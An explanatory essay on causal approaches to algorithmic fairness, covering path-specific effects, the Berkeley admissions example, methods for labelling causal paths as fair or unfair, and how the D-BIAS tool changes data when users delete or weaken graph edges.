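# Who should decide which causal pathways are unfair in interactive bias mitigation tools

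## Causal pathways from a protected attribute to a decision

Employers, banks and courts use statistical models to help decide whom to hire, whom to lend to and whom to release before trial. These models learn from past records, so where past decisions disadvantaged women or a racial minority, the models tend to repeat the disadvantage. In debiasing, an analyst changes the data, the model or its outputs to reduce the unwanted influence of a characteristic such as gender. This requires a judgement about which influences are unwanted. Gender can affect a hiring decision by several routes at once, and people who oppose discrimination may still disagree about which routes are discriminatory. Some software leaves that judgement to its user, which raises the question of whether the user should make it.

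A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination or on which people have reason to suspect it. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) observe in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that discrimination law lists the attributes for employment, credit and housing, while elsewhere the choice depends on local history and the task. Attributes can also matter in combination. Mitchell and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's analysis of lawsuits that Black women lost because they could not show discrimination against women in general or against Black people in general.

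Deleting the protected attribute from the data before training the model is rarely enough to remove bias. Ghai and Mueller (2022) explain in *D-BIAS* that bias can persist through other variables correlated with the attribute, such as postcode, which can correlate with race. Finding the bias that remains requires mapping how the attribute affects the decision.

In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow (an edge) from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. A causal path is a chain of arrows from the protected attribute to the outcome. Mitchell and colleagues use the example of race and hiring. If an employer treats Black and white applicants differently because of their race, there is a direct path, a single arrow from race to hiring. If race also affects how much education people obtain, and the employer hires by education, there is also an indirect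 path, race → education → hiring. Education is then a mediator, a variable that the attribute influences and that in turn influences the outcome.

Some of the association between race and hiring may not come through these chains. In the same graph, a long historical process shapes both an applicant's race and the social position of the family the applicant is born into, and that position also affects hiring. Race and hiring are then associated partly because they share a cause, a connection statisticians call a back-door path. The causal definitions of fairness that Mitchell and colleagues survey permit this association because it is not an effect of race, but researchers on health disparities count it as part of the disparity. A tool that lists only causal paths will not show it to users.

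### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The standard example of an indirect path comes from the University of California, Berkeley, which considered 12,763 applicants for graduate study in 101 departments in the autumn of 1973. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports that the university as a whole admitted 44.2% of its 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of its 4,321 female applicants. According to the refsmmat report *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016), the university was never sued over this difference, though many textbooks say it was; an associate dean feared a lawsuit, and officials asked the statistician Peter Bickel to look at the figures.

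In a 1975 paper, Bickel, Eugene Hammel and J. William O'Connell compared men's and women's admissions department by department, because departments at Berkeley chose their own students. Women's disadvantage almost disappeared. Of 85 departments, 4 showed a significant bias against women and 6 a significant bias against men. After allowing for where people had applied, they found a small but statistically significant advantage for women.

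The six largest departments, which received over a third of the applicants, show how this can happen. The figures come from Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*:

| Department | Women applying | Men applying | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 | 825 | 82% | 62% |
| B | 25 | 560 | 68% | 63% |
| C | 593 | 325 | 34% | 37% |
| D | 375 | 417 | 35% | 33% |
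| E | 393 | 191 | 24% | 28% |
| F | 341 | 373 | 7% | 6% |
| All six | 1,835 | 2,691 | 30% | 45% |

Departments A and B admitted well over half of their applicants. Just over half of the men applied to one of these departments, compared with 7% of the women.

The totals for the six departments and for the whole campus are easy to confuse, and researchers have confused them. Ghai and Mueller give 44% and 30% as the "overall" rates, but these are the rates for the six departments (the men's rate there is about 44.5%, which can round to 44% or 45%). Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, give 44% and 34%, which are the campus rates with the second truncated instead of rounded. The confusion matters because the gap between men's and women's rates is under 10 percentage points for the campus and over 14 for the six departments.

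The causal graph for this case links sex, department and admission. Sex influences the choice of department, and department influences admission because some departments admit a far larger share of their applicants than others. There may also be a direct arrow from sex to admission. To remove the department path from the comparison, one can ask what the admission rates would have been if men and women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions. Freedman and colleagues calculate this by weighting each department's admission rates by its share of all 4,526 applicants. The resulting rates are 39% for men and 43% for women, so a 15-point gap against women becomes a 4-point gap in their favour. Nearly all of those 4 points come from Department A, so the figure is a poor guide to the other five departments. Such an average can also hide unfairness completely because, as Bhadane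 and colleagues note, a department that favours men and another that favours women may cancel out.

On this reading, the whole gap ran through choice of department, but that does not settle whether the gap was fair. Bickel and his co-authors thought that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole, and they placed the cause earlier, writing of women "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Much of the later literature follows them and treats the department path as fair and the direct arrow as the only unfair one. But some departments might have advertised in a way that put women off, had a reputation for treating them badly, or paid their female students less. Each of these would act through the same two arrows and could have produced the table above.

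### A hiring example in points

Suppose a firm scores every applicant. It adds 1 point for each hour the applicant works per week and 2 points for each year of experience, and it subtracts 3 points if the applicant is a woman, perhaps because it fitted its formula to biased records. On average, the women who apply work 5 fewer hours a week than the men and have 2 fewer years of experience.

A man who works 40 hours a week and has 10 years' experience scores 40 + 20 = 60. A woman who differs from him exactly as the average woman differs from the average man works 35 hours and has 8 years' experience, and she scores 35 + 16 − 3 = 48. The gap of 12 points divides among the paths like this:

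| Causal path | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| gender → weekly hours → score | 5 hours × 1 point | 5 |
| gender → experience → score | 2 years × 2 points | 4 |
| gender → score | direct penalty | 3 |
| All paths | 5 + 4 + 3 | 12 |

The total effect is found by multiplying the effect sizes along each path and then adding the results. The calculation is this simple because every relationship in the example is linear and no arrow joins hours to experience. Such an arrow would add a fourth path.

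Deleting gender from the formula removes only the direct path. If the firm leaves its other weights alone, 9 of the 12 points remain. If it fits a new formula to the old scores without the gender column, more than 9 may remain, because hours and experience carry information about gender and their weights can take on part of the old penalty. The firm therefore still has to decide whether the other two paths are fair. Someone who objects only to the direct penalty will want to remove 3 points, while someone who also objects to marking applicants down for shorter hours will want to remove 8.

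### Measuring a path

How many points each path carries is a question of fact, which an analyst can answer from the firm's records if the graph is right. The analyst fits the score as a weighted sum of hours, experience and gender, which recovers the weights of 1, 2 and −3. Comparing the average man with the average woman gives differences of 5 hours and 2 years, and the analyst multiplies each difference by its weight. This is harder when the relationships are not linear. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the effect through a chosen set of paths for the general case and gave conditions for estimating it from experiments or ordinary records.

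Those conditions concern the graph. Makhlouf and colleagues call a quantity identifiable when the graph and the data together determine a single value for it. An imaginary example of theirs shows how much the graph contributes. An automated system fires 5.8% of the teachers whose classes began the year with weak pupils, and 5.8% of those whose classes began with strong ones. These equal rates are misleading because the neighbourhood of the school influences both the level of the pupils and the decision to fire, which makes it a confounder, a common cause that distorts the comparison. Once Makhlouf and colleagues allow for the neighbourhood, the chance of dismissal is 13% with a weak class and about 4% with a strong one.

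Reversing one arrow, so that the level of the pupils influences the neighbourhood, makes the neighbourhood a mediator. There is then nothing to adjust for, and the same records imply a total effect of zero. Nobody would believe this second graph, but the records fit both, so ruling it out takes knowledge about schools.

The statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel's analysis of Berkeley admissions on the grounds that some further variable, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both the choice of department and the chance of admission. If so, the men and women who applied to the same department may also have differed in residence, and comparing their admission rates would mix the effect of residence with that of sex. Bhadane and colleagues reanalyzed the data for the six largest departments, allowing for any such unrecorded influence. They found that the data are compatible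 with a graph that has no direct arrow from sex to admission but do not establish that the arrow is absent. They conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from the available data. This is a much weaker conclusion than the usual one, that the departmental figures show the university was not biased.

### Deciding whether a path is unfair

Even if the graph is right and everybody accepts the 5, the 4 and the 3, these numbers don't show whether any of the paths is unfair. The hours path could carry the same 5 points in a firm where women work shorter hours because they prefer to and in one where they do so because managers give the long shifts to men.

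More facts would help here, since most people would judge the two firms differently, but often facts alone would not be enough. Two recruiters may agree that women in their trade work fewer hours because they do most of the childcare, and agree on how many hours and how many points are involved, yet still disagree about whether an employer may reward the hours. Their disagreement is normative, so a larger dataset would not resolve it.

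The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) gives an example in which an analyst must decide which paths are fair before choosing a comparison. An employer does not call back a Black high-school student with a grade average of 3.7. To test for discrimination, the analyst asks what would have happened to a comparable white student. If race affects grades only in ways the analyst considers fair, the comparable student also has a 3.7. If the analyst considers part of the effect unfair, the comparable student probably has a higher average, because the analyst must undo that part before matching the two. Mitchell and colleagues see it as a merit of causal language that it makes such value judgements explicit, so that people can discuss them using a graph.

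The factual question cannot be separated perfectly from the normative one, partly because it is unclear what the word "gender" at the start of the arrows refers to. Mitchell and colleagues describe a dispute about this. Pearl accepts questions about what would have happened if a Black applicant had been white, without specifying how that would come about. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins accept only questions about well-defined changes, such as putting a different name on the applicant's CV. In the hiring example, a different name on a CV cannot alter the years of experience its owner has already accumulated, so on Hernán and Robins's view the 4-point path is not an effect of gender, and nobody would be asked to judge it.

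People also draw different graphs. In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez (2026) simulated two credit assessors who used the same German loan data but whose graphs differed by a single arrow. The difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions was 59 percentage points for one assessor and 17 for the other, and the assessors disagreed on 21.7% of individual loans. Álvarez treats such graphs as worldviews and does not assume that one of them is true. This seems to go too far as a general rule, because whether a firm's managers gave the long shifts to men is a question of fact. But when the evidence cannot settle which of two graphs is right, someone still has to choose one, and that choice may change whether the decisions are judged fair.

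D-BIAS, a tool built by Ghai and Mueller, infers an initial causal graph from a table of data and computes every causal path from the protected attribute to the outcome. The user then decides which paths are fair. Ghai and Mueller consider a direct path always unfair, so the real decision is about the indirect ones. Silva, an earlier tool, also displays a causal graph, but it only helps users find bias and cannot remove it. A recruitment dashboard in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) lets users mark arrows in a graph of seven applicant attributes as unacceptable, but the marks change nothing on the dashboard's other pages.

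In D-BIAS, the user's choices change the data. Users first correct the causal graph and then debias it, and they can delete an arrow at either stage. During correction, deleting the arrow from gender to weekly hours means that gender does not influence hours, while during debiasing it means that gender does influence them but should not.

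## What labelling a path fair or unfair does mathematically

To remove the influence of one path and keep that of the others, an analyst has to consider a hypothetical case in which the protected attribute has one value along that path and another value along all the others. An example is an applicant whom the firm treats as a man and who has a man's experience but works a woman's hours. The path-specific effect is the difference between the average outcome in such a case and the average outcome when the attribute has the same value along every path.

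### The path-specific effect

In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) write the hypothetical case with a single mediator as Y(a, M(a′)). This is the outcome Y if the attribute were a but the mediator M took the value it would have had under a′. Statisticians call it a nested counterfactual because one hypothetical is inside another. Suppose smoking damages health partly through smoke, which causes lung cancer, and partly through nicotine. Someone who wears a nicotine patch takes in a smoker's nicotine and a non-smoker's smoke. If M is lung cancer, that person's health is Y(smoker, M(non-smoker)).

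In the hiring example, the score Y depends on gender, hours (H) and experience (X). If men are the baseline, the effect of being a woman along the hours path is

E[Y(man, H(woman), X(man))] − E[Y(man, H(man), X(man))]

where E stands for the average. For the man with 40 hours and 10 years' experience and the woman who differs from him as the average woman does, the first term is 35 + 20 = 55 and the second is 40 + 20 = 60. The effect is −5, the same 5 points as before.

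Because the example is linear, multiplying the coefficients along the path gives the same result (−5 × 1), and this also works for longer paths. Suppose each year of experience adds half an hour to an applicant's weekly work. Women have 2 fewer years of experience, which then accounts for 1 of the 5 fewer hours they work. The 5 points therefore divide into 4 through gender → hours → score and 1 through gender → experience → hours → score (−2 × 0.5 × 1 = −1).

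Multiplying coefficients is not enough to measure a path's effect when the size of one effect depends on another variable. At Berkeley, women's admission rate was 20 points higher than men's in Department A and within 5 points of men's in the other five departments. If women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions as men, their rates in each department imply that 51.5% would have got in, compared with 44.5% of men, a direct effect of 7 points in women's favour. If men had applied in the same proportions as women, 30.3% would have got in, which is also the women's rate, so the direct effect is zero. The department path accounts for 14 points with men as the baseline and 21 with women. An analyst has to choose a baseline before anyone labels a path, and the choice changes how much of the gap is removed by labelling the path unfair.

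### Labelling variables and labelling paths

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls judging every path "tedious in practice" and labels variables instead. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if some chain of arrows reaches it from the attribute without passing through a resolving variable. At Berkeley, someone who accepts the choice of department as resolving only has to examine the direct arrow from the attribute to the decision.

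Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptic's viewpoint because it treats every path as suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable. The benevolent viewpoint accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy, a variable such as a name that stands in for the attribute. The sceptic therefore removes paths nobody has considered, while the benevolent analyst keeps them.

Labels on variables are coarser than labels on paths. If hours is labelled a resolving variable, gender → hours → score counts as fair, but so does gender → experience → hours → score, even if the person choosing the labels thinks women's shorter careers are themselves the result of discrimination. The effect of the labels also depends on the causal graph. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, even after the resolving variables have been chosen, no criterion that uses only the data can in general determine whether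 a predictor shows unresolved discrimination.

Nabi and Shpitser turn the label "unfair" on a path into a constraint on the model. The analyst estimates the effect along the unfair paths, sets an allowed range for it, and looks for the best-fitting model that stays within that range. They call the result a "fair world". Their first test used records from COMPAS, Northpointe's software for scoring defendants' risk of reoffending. They assumed that the path from race through prior convictions was fair and the direct path unfair. In an unconstrained model, the direct path made the predicted odds of reoffending 1.3 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Holding that ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while deleting race from the model lowered it to 64.0%.

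Labels are easy to get backwards. Nabi and Shpitser also describe a construction agency that can fairly prefer some applicants because of a strength test, but not because of gender itself or number of children. Yet their formula for the effect to be minimised is for the path through the strength test, the one they described as fair.

A constrained model must still score new applicants, whose hours and experience already reflect the unfair paths. Nabi and Shpitser average over the affected variables and ignore the applicant's own values. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that this discards fair information, and they correct each person's values instead. Suppose a woman works 38 hours and has 12 years' experience, so her old score is 38 + 24 − 3 = 59. Women average 35 hours and men 40, and a user has labelled the hours path and the direct path unfair.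 The correction takes the 3 hours she works above the women's average, adds them to the men's average to give 43, and drops the 3-point direct penalty. Her new score is 43 + 24 = 67.

On a standard dataset of American incomes, both teams removed the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status. Nabi and Shpitser's method reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. Chiappa and Gillam's method kept accuracy at about 80% at one stage of training, but when they trained longer to make the corrected information independent of sex, accuracy fell to 74%, no better than a dummy classifier's. Their method also needs stronger assumptions. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that carrying a person's own information over into a hypothetical world requires an explicit model of the unobserved randomness, in this case whatever made this woman work 3 hours more than average.

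In *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, Chockler and Halpern (2022) have the regulator who certifies a bank's lending software decide the labels. The bank asks the regulator to treat certain variables, such as salary, as "allowed", their term for resolving variables. The software is fair if changing an applicant's gender while holding the allowed variables fixed never changes the decision. Because this must hold for every applicant, a benefit to one woman cannot make up for a harm to another.

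Allowing an extra variable can make the test harder to pass. In one example, a bank lends to anyone who has a high salary or low impulsivity. All the women have low salaries and low impulsivity, and all the men have high salaries and high impulsivity, so everyone gets a loan and the software is fair. Suppose the regulator then allows gender to affect loans through salary. The test now keeps a woman's low salary fixed while changing her gender, so her impulsivity becomes high and the bank refuses her. The software fails because the effects through salary and impulsivity had cancelled each other out, and the test now measures only the effect through impulsivity.

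### Two rules for a row of labels

Most of these methods restrict only the unfair paths. This is a weakness, because a refitted formula can shift part of the old penalty onto a fair path. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) adds a rule for the fair paths.

They write the labels as a row of zeros and ones, with one entry for each path. A path gets a 1 if it is in the business necessity set, the paths whose influence may remain because they are legitimate for the decision, and a 0 if it is not. Let Cᵢ(A, Y) be the effect of the attribute A along path i on the real outcome Y, and Cᵢ(A, Ŷ) its effect on the prediction Ŷ. The rules are:

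- for a path labelled 0, Cᵢ(A, Ŷ) = 0;
- for a path labelled 1, Cᵢ(A, Ŷ) = Cᵢ(A, Y).

Labelling a path 1 therefore means reproducing its effect, not ignoring the path. If the firm's old scores count as the real outcome, labelling the experience path fair keeps its effect at 4 points, even if a year of experience deserves only 2. A recruiter who thinks experience is relevant but overvalued cannot express that opinion with a label.

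The two extreme rows correspond to well-known definitions of fairness. The row of all zeros yields statistical parity, where the prediction carries no information about the protected attribute. The row of all ones yields predictive parity, where men and women who receive the same prediction have the same outcomes on average. A predictor cannot satisfy both unless the outcome is unrelated to the attribute, and many researchers have taken this to mean that one must choose between them. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that the two definitions are the ends of a spectrum, with every other row in between.

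This result needs two qualifications. First, Plečko and Bareinboim give the back-door association its own label, alongside the direct and indirect effects, so in a tool that lists only causal paths, a user can label every path unfair and still leave a gap between the groups. Second, their rules concern average effects. A predictor could reproduce all of them, otherwise be random noise, and lack predictive parity. The most accurate predictor that obeys the all-ones row does have predictive parity.

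The checking algorithm takes the data, the labels and a predictor, and checks each effect in turn. If an effect's label is 1, the algorithm computes the effect on both the real outcome and the prediction, and requires the two to be equal. If the label is 0, it computes only the effect on the prediction and requires it to be zero. The predictor fails if any effect doesn't meet its requirement. With real data, the analyst uses statistical tests to allow for chance differences.

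Suppose the firm labels experience fair and the other two paths unfair. A formula that deletes gender and keeps the other weights has an effect of 5 points through hours, 4 through experience and 0 directly. It fails because the effect through hours must be 0. A formula that also drops hours but gives 3 points for each year of experience has an effect of 0 through hours, 6 through experience and 0 directly. It fails because the effect through experience must stay at 4. A formula that gives 2 points for each year of experience and ignores everything else passes.

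Taken literally, the algorithm would reject Chiappa and Gillam's correction, because neither the direct effect nor the effect through hours is zero. Adding 5 hours to every woman's total gives women a direct bonus of 5 points, which cancels the 5 points they lose through hours and leaves the desired gap of 4 points.

Plečko and Bareinboim ran the check on the COMPAS records, supposing that a court had ruled the direct and indirect effects of race unfair and the association through age and sex fair. Northpointe's predictions failed the check on both unfair effects. Race raised the predicted rate of reoffending by 6 percentage points directly and by 7.7 points through juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge. In actual reoffending, the direct effect was about zero and the indirect effect was 5.1 points. The predictions might have failed even if the indirect path had been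 labelled fair, because the predicted indirect effect would then have had to match the actual one, and the two estimates' margins of error barely overlap.

### Eight labellings of one gap

Each of the three paths can be labelled fair or unfair, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. In the hiring example, the gap that remains is the sum of the effects along the paths labelled fair. The last column of the table gives the new score of the woman who works 35 hours and has 8 years' experience, if the firm corrects women's scores and leaves men's unchanged. Her old score was 48, and the man she is compared with scores 60.

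| Hours (5) | Experience (4) | Direct (3) | Remaining gap | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 57 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 56 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 55 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 53 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 52 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 51 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 48 |

If she competes for one job with a man who scores 54, she gets it under four of the eight labellings. The records, the graph and the measured effects are the same in every row. D-BIAS always treats the direct path as unfair, which leaves four rows, with gaps of 0, 4, 5 and 9 points. She gets the job in three of these and loses it only if the user accepts both hours and experience as fair.

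The number of rows doubles with each additional path, so a graph with ten paths has 1,024.

### The accuracy lost by closing a path

*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) defines the path-specific excess loss as the increase in a predictor's error when the analyst labels one more path unfair, which requires the effect along that path to be zero. The increase is the difference in error between the best predictor that obeys the old labels and the best one that obeys the new labels.

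Suppose that half the firm's applicants are women and that hours have a standard deviation of 6 among applicants of the same gender. The firm labels experience fair and considers closing the other two paths. Its new predictions are a weighted sum plus a constant, and it measures error as their average squared difference from the old scores. If it closes the direct path, it minimizes the error by splitting the 3-point penalty evenly between men and women. Every prediction then differs from the old score by 1.5 points, so the error is 1.5² = 2.25. If it also closes the hours path, the predictions leave out an 8-point difference between men and women (4² = 16) and all the variation in hours within each gender (6² = 36), so the error rises to 52.

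Closing the hours path second therefore adds 49.75 to the loss. If the firm closes it first, that adds 42.25, and closing the direct path then adds 9.75 instead of 2.25. Because the increase depends on the order, Plečko and Bareinboim average over all orders, a method from game theory called the Shapley value. The average increase is 6 for the direct path and 46 for the hours path. Of that 46, 36 comes from discarding differences in hours between people of the same gender, which Chiappa and Gillam's correction would have kept.

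In the COMPAS data, closing the indirect path lowered a standard measure of how well a score ranks people by about 12%, while closing the direct path barely lowered it. In census data on salaries, removing the direct effect of gender sacrificed the least accuracy relative to how much it reduced the gap. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension.

Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded outcome. In the hiring example, the excess loss of 2.25 comes from no longer reproducing a penalty for being a woman, which is hardly a drawback if the penalty came from biased records. A high excess loss is better evidence for keeping a path when the outcome is something like loan repayment, which the lender did not simply decide. Even then, it does not settle whether to label the path fair. In a story that Plečko and Bareinboim attach to some credit data,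 a bank finds that closing the indirect path would reduce the gap between men and women with some loss of accuracy. After talking to a regulatory consultant, the bank keeps the path on the grounds that the mediators reflect customers' spending behaviour.

### Fair and unfair paths that share an arrow

Some combinations of labels require an effect that cannot be estimated from the data. In the variant where experience brings longer hours, a user might accept gender → experience → score because experienced people do the job better, but reject gender → experience → hours → score because managers hand out shifts by seniority. Measuring the rejected path alone requires Y(man, H(man, X(woman)), X(man)), the score of an applicant who has a woman's experience when managers assign the hours and a man's experience when the firm scores the applicant.

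A variable in this position is called a recanting witness. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows how to tell from the shape of the graph when path-specific effects can be measured. In the linear example, the effect along the rejected path can be measured, and it is 1 point. Measuring it becomes difficult when the mediators interact.

Imagine a trade with two training tracks, each taken by half of the men and half of the women. Each track issues its own certificate, and employers hire anyone whose certificate matches their training, so everyone is hired. The effect along gender → training → certificate → hiring depends on whether a man would still be hired if he kept his own training but held the certificate he would have had as a woman. If gender made no difference to anyone's choice of track, the certificate would still match and the effect would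 be zero. If everyone would have chosen the other track had their gender been different, the certificate would never match and the effect would be 100 percentage points. Both cases produce the same records, and no experiment could tell them apart, because nobody can observe which track one person would choose both as a man and as a woman. Shpitser's *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) shows more generally that two models can share a graph and agree on all observations and experiments while disagreeing about a path-specific effect.

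*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) gives a simple form of the condition for graphs without hidden common causes. Each arrow leaving the attribute can carry only one value, so all paths that begin with the same arrow must have the same label. In the variant with four paths, this rules out 8 of the 16 possible rows unless the analyst adds assumptions such as linearity. The limit still applies in recent work, such as *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026).

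When a path's effect cannot be determined, an analyst can calculate the highest and lowest values that the data permit, as *PC-Fairness* (2019) does. Nabi and Shpitser suggest constraining a larger set of paths whose joint effect the data do determine. This limits the unfair path's effect only if the effects in the set do not offset one another, and it may remove influence that the user considers fair. A third option is to delete arrows from the graph until the effect becomes measurable. Nabi and Shpitser reject this as "redefining success" because the new graph no longer describes what the analyst believes.

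### Where the labels come from

All of these methods take the labels as an input, but the papers differ on who should supply them. Nabi and Shpitser call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue". A fitness test, for example, may be a fair reason for a decision in construction but not in accounting. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018), which extends their method to sequences of decisions, calls for input from "policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists, or the general public". Chockler and Halpern leave the decision to the regulator, perhaps with advice from interested parties, and expect some of its decisions to end in court. Plečko and Bareinboim write that the business necessity set is "usually fixed through societal consensus and legal requirements". *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (Suk, 2026), which covers educational testing, treats a pupil's ability as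 a resolving variable and adds that justifying permissible paths requires "substantive and normative judgments". The Alan Turing Institute's guide for practitioners, *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, calls the choice "a subjective decision".

The researchers mostly chose the labels in their examples themselves. Nabi and Shpitser assumed "for illustration" that race could fairly affect predicted reoffending through prior convictions. Plečko and Bareinboim, using COMPAS data from the same Florida county, imagined a court that ruled this path unfair, and they describe their choice of labels as arbitrary. These two examples therefore don't show what the societal consensus about that path is, if there is one.

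## How a user's choice changes the data in D-BIAS

D-BIAS takes a table of past records and returns an altered copy, which an analyst can use to train a model. The user's opinions about causal paths affect the copy only through changes to single edges of the causal graph. Ghai and Mueller published the algorithm that turns these changes into new data, so a reader can trace how a user's judgement alters an individual record.

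### Building and correcting the graph

The user loads a table and names the outcome, which must have two values, such as hired and not hired. D-BIAS then infers an initial causal graph with the PC algorithm, a causal discovery method. The algorithm starts with an edge between every pair of variables. It removes an edge if the two variables are statistically independent, either on their own or after controlling for other variables, and then applies rules to work out which way the remaining edges point.

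The rules leave some edges without a direction. The algorithm also assumes that the table contains every common cause of the variables in it. Ghai and Mueller tested this on hiring records they had generated, so they knew the true graph. They left applicants' scholastic aptitude out of the table, and the algorithm drew a false edge between SAT scores and grade averages, probably because aptitude influences both.

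D-BIAS next estimates each edge's strength by fitting every variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes, much as the analyst did with the firm's scores in the earlier hiring example. For categorical variables, it uses a related model that gives a probability for each category. The screen shows stronger edges as wider lines, with positive effects in green, negative effects in red and undirected edges in orange.

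The user can add, delete, reverse or direct edges. After each correction, D-BIAS shows the change in the Bayesian information criterion, a score that weighs the graph's fit to the data against its complexity. A drop in the score means a better fit. In one dataset, the algorithm had drawn an edge from marital status to gender. Ghai and Mueller reversed it because people have a gender before they marry.

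### From a verdict on a path to a change in an edge

Once the graph looks right, the user selects the protected attribute and the outcome and presses "Find Paths". D-BIAS lists every causal path between them, and clicking on a path highlights it in the graph. Ghai and Mueller ask the user to decide which edges make a path unfair, switch from "Refine" to "Debias", and delete or weaken those edges. The interface they describe has no button for marking a path as fair or unfair. The log shows which edges the user changed and which variables were affected, but contains no path labels.

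A slider changes an edge's strength by between −100%, which deletes the edge, and +100%, which doubles its strength, so users can also increase bias. *FairPlay* (2025), a multi-user game built on D-BIAS, keeps the strength adjustment but does not let players add, delete or reverse edges.

### Simulating the new records

D-BIAS simulates a new column for the variable at the head of each changed edge, and for every variable further along the arrows. It copies all the other columns unchanged. It computes a simulated variable y from its direct causes x₁, x₂ and so on:

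y = Σ αᵢβᵢxᵢ + ε + Σ (1 − αᵢ)βᵢrᵢ

Here βᵢ is the estimated strength of the edge from xᵢ to y, and ε is the intercept of the fitted model. The scaling factor αᵢ is 1 for an edge the user left unchanged, 0.65 for an edge weakened by 35% and 0 for a deleted edge. The random number rᵢ comes from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as xᵢ. When the user deletes an edge, rᵢ therefore replaces xᵢ in the calculation of y.

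Finally, D-BIAS adjusts the simulated columns to resemble the originals. It rescales each numerical column to its original mean and standard deviation. For a categorical column, it adjusts the predicted probabilities in small steps until about as many people fall into each category as before.

At the firm from the earlier sections, half the applicants are women, and hours have a standard deviation of 6 within each gender. If gender is the only cause of hours in the graph, the fitted model predicts 40 hours for a man and 5 fewer for a woman. When the user deletes gender → hours, each applicant's hours become 40 − 5r, where r is random and averages 0.5. D-BIAS then stretches these values to the original standard deviation of 6.5 around the original mean of 37.5.

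In the modified data, men and women work the same hours on average, as the user intended. However, an applicant's new hours don't depend on the hours they actually work, because the equation has no term for how far a person differs from others of the same gender. Chiappa and Gillam's correction kept that difference and turned a woman's 38 hours into 43, whereas D-BIAS might give her 30 or 45.

Weakening an edge can widen the gap the user meant to narrow. If the user weakens gender → hours by 5%, the equation gives nearly all the men about 40 hours and nearly all the women about 35, because individual differences have disappeared and the random term is tiny. Rescaling then restores the standard deviation to 6.5 by spreading the two clusters apart, which increases the gap between men and women from 5 hours to about 13. Weakening the edge by half still leaves a gap of about 9 hours. The gap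 falls below its original size only when the user weakens the edge by more than about 71%.

Ghai and Mueller warn that each simulated variable adds a modelling error. They say this error is typically small but can outweigh a minor change, such as 5%. The error is large in this example because gender explains only about 15% of the variation in hours. It would be smaller for a variable that the graph predicts well.

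Rescaling also affects the paths the user wants to keep. Suppose the user considers only the experience path fair and deletes gender → hours and gender → score. (D-BIAS requires a two-valued outcome, so the score here is a numerical variable that feeds into the hiring decision.) If experience has a standard deviation of 3 years among applicants of the same gender, the simulated scores have the desired gap of 4 points. However, their standard deviation is about 7, compared with 10.4 originally. Rescaling multiplies every difference by about 1.5, so the gap becomes 6 points. Under Plečko and Bareinboim's rule, a fair path should keep its effect of 4 points.

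The published descriptions also differ on the random term. In *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*, Ghai (2023) draws the random number from the distribution of the simulated variable instead of the distribution of its cause. With the same labels, this version adds so much noise before the rescaling that the gap shrinks to about 0.9 points.

### Results on three datasets

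Ghai and Mueller's main demonstration uses 3,000 people from the Adult Income dataset, taken from the 1994 US census. In their sample, 31% of the men and 12% of the women earned more than $50,000. D-BIAS listed four causal paths from gender to income. Two began with the edge gender → marital status. Most of the men in the data were married and most of the women were single, which Ghai and Mueller attributed to sampling bias, so they deleted that edge. They also deleted gender → work class (the type of employer) and gender → hours per week, which they considered socially undesirable. They kept hours per week → income, which they considered desirable.

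These deletions reduced the gap from 19 percentage points to 6 and raised the share of women earning above $50,000 to 21%. Ghai and Mueller also tried a milder version, which left a gap of 9 points. In it, they deleted the edge to marital status and weakened the edges to work class by 25% and to hours by 75%. To compare Black women with white men, they made the full set of deletions and also deleted the edges from race to work class and to marital status. This more than doubled the share of Black women with high incomes.

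Ghai and Mueller kept hours per week → income, but their three deletions cut all four paths from gender to income. In effect, they labelled every path unfair, so the gap should have disappeared. They suggest that the remaining 6 points may come from variables missing from the data or from relationships too complicated for a linear model.

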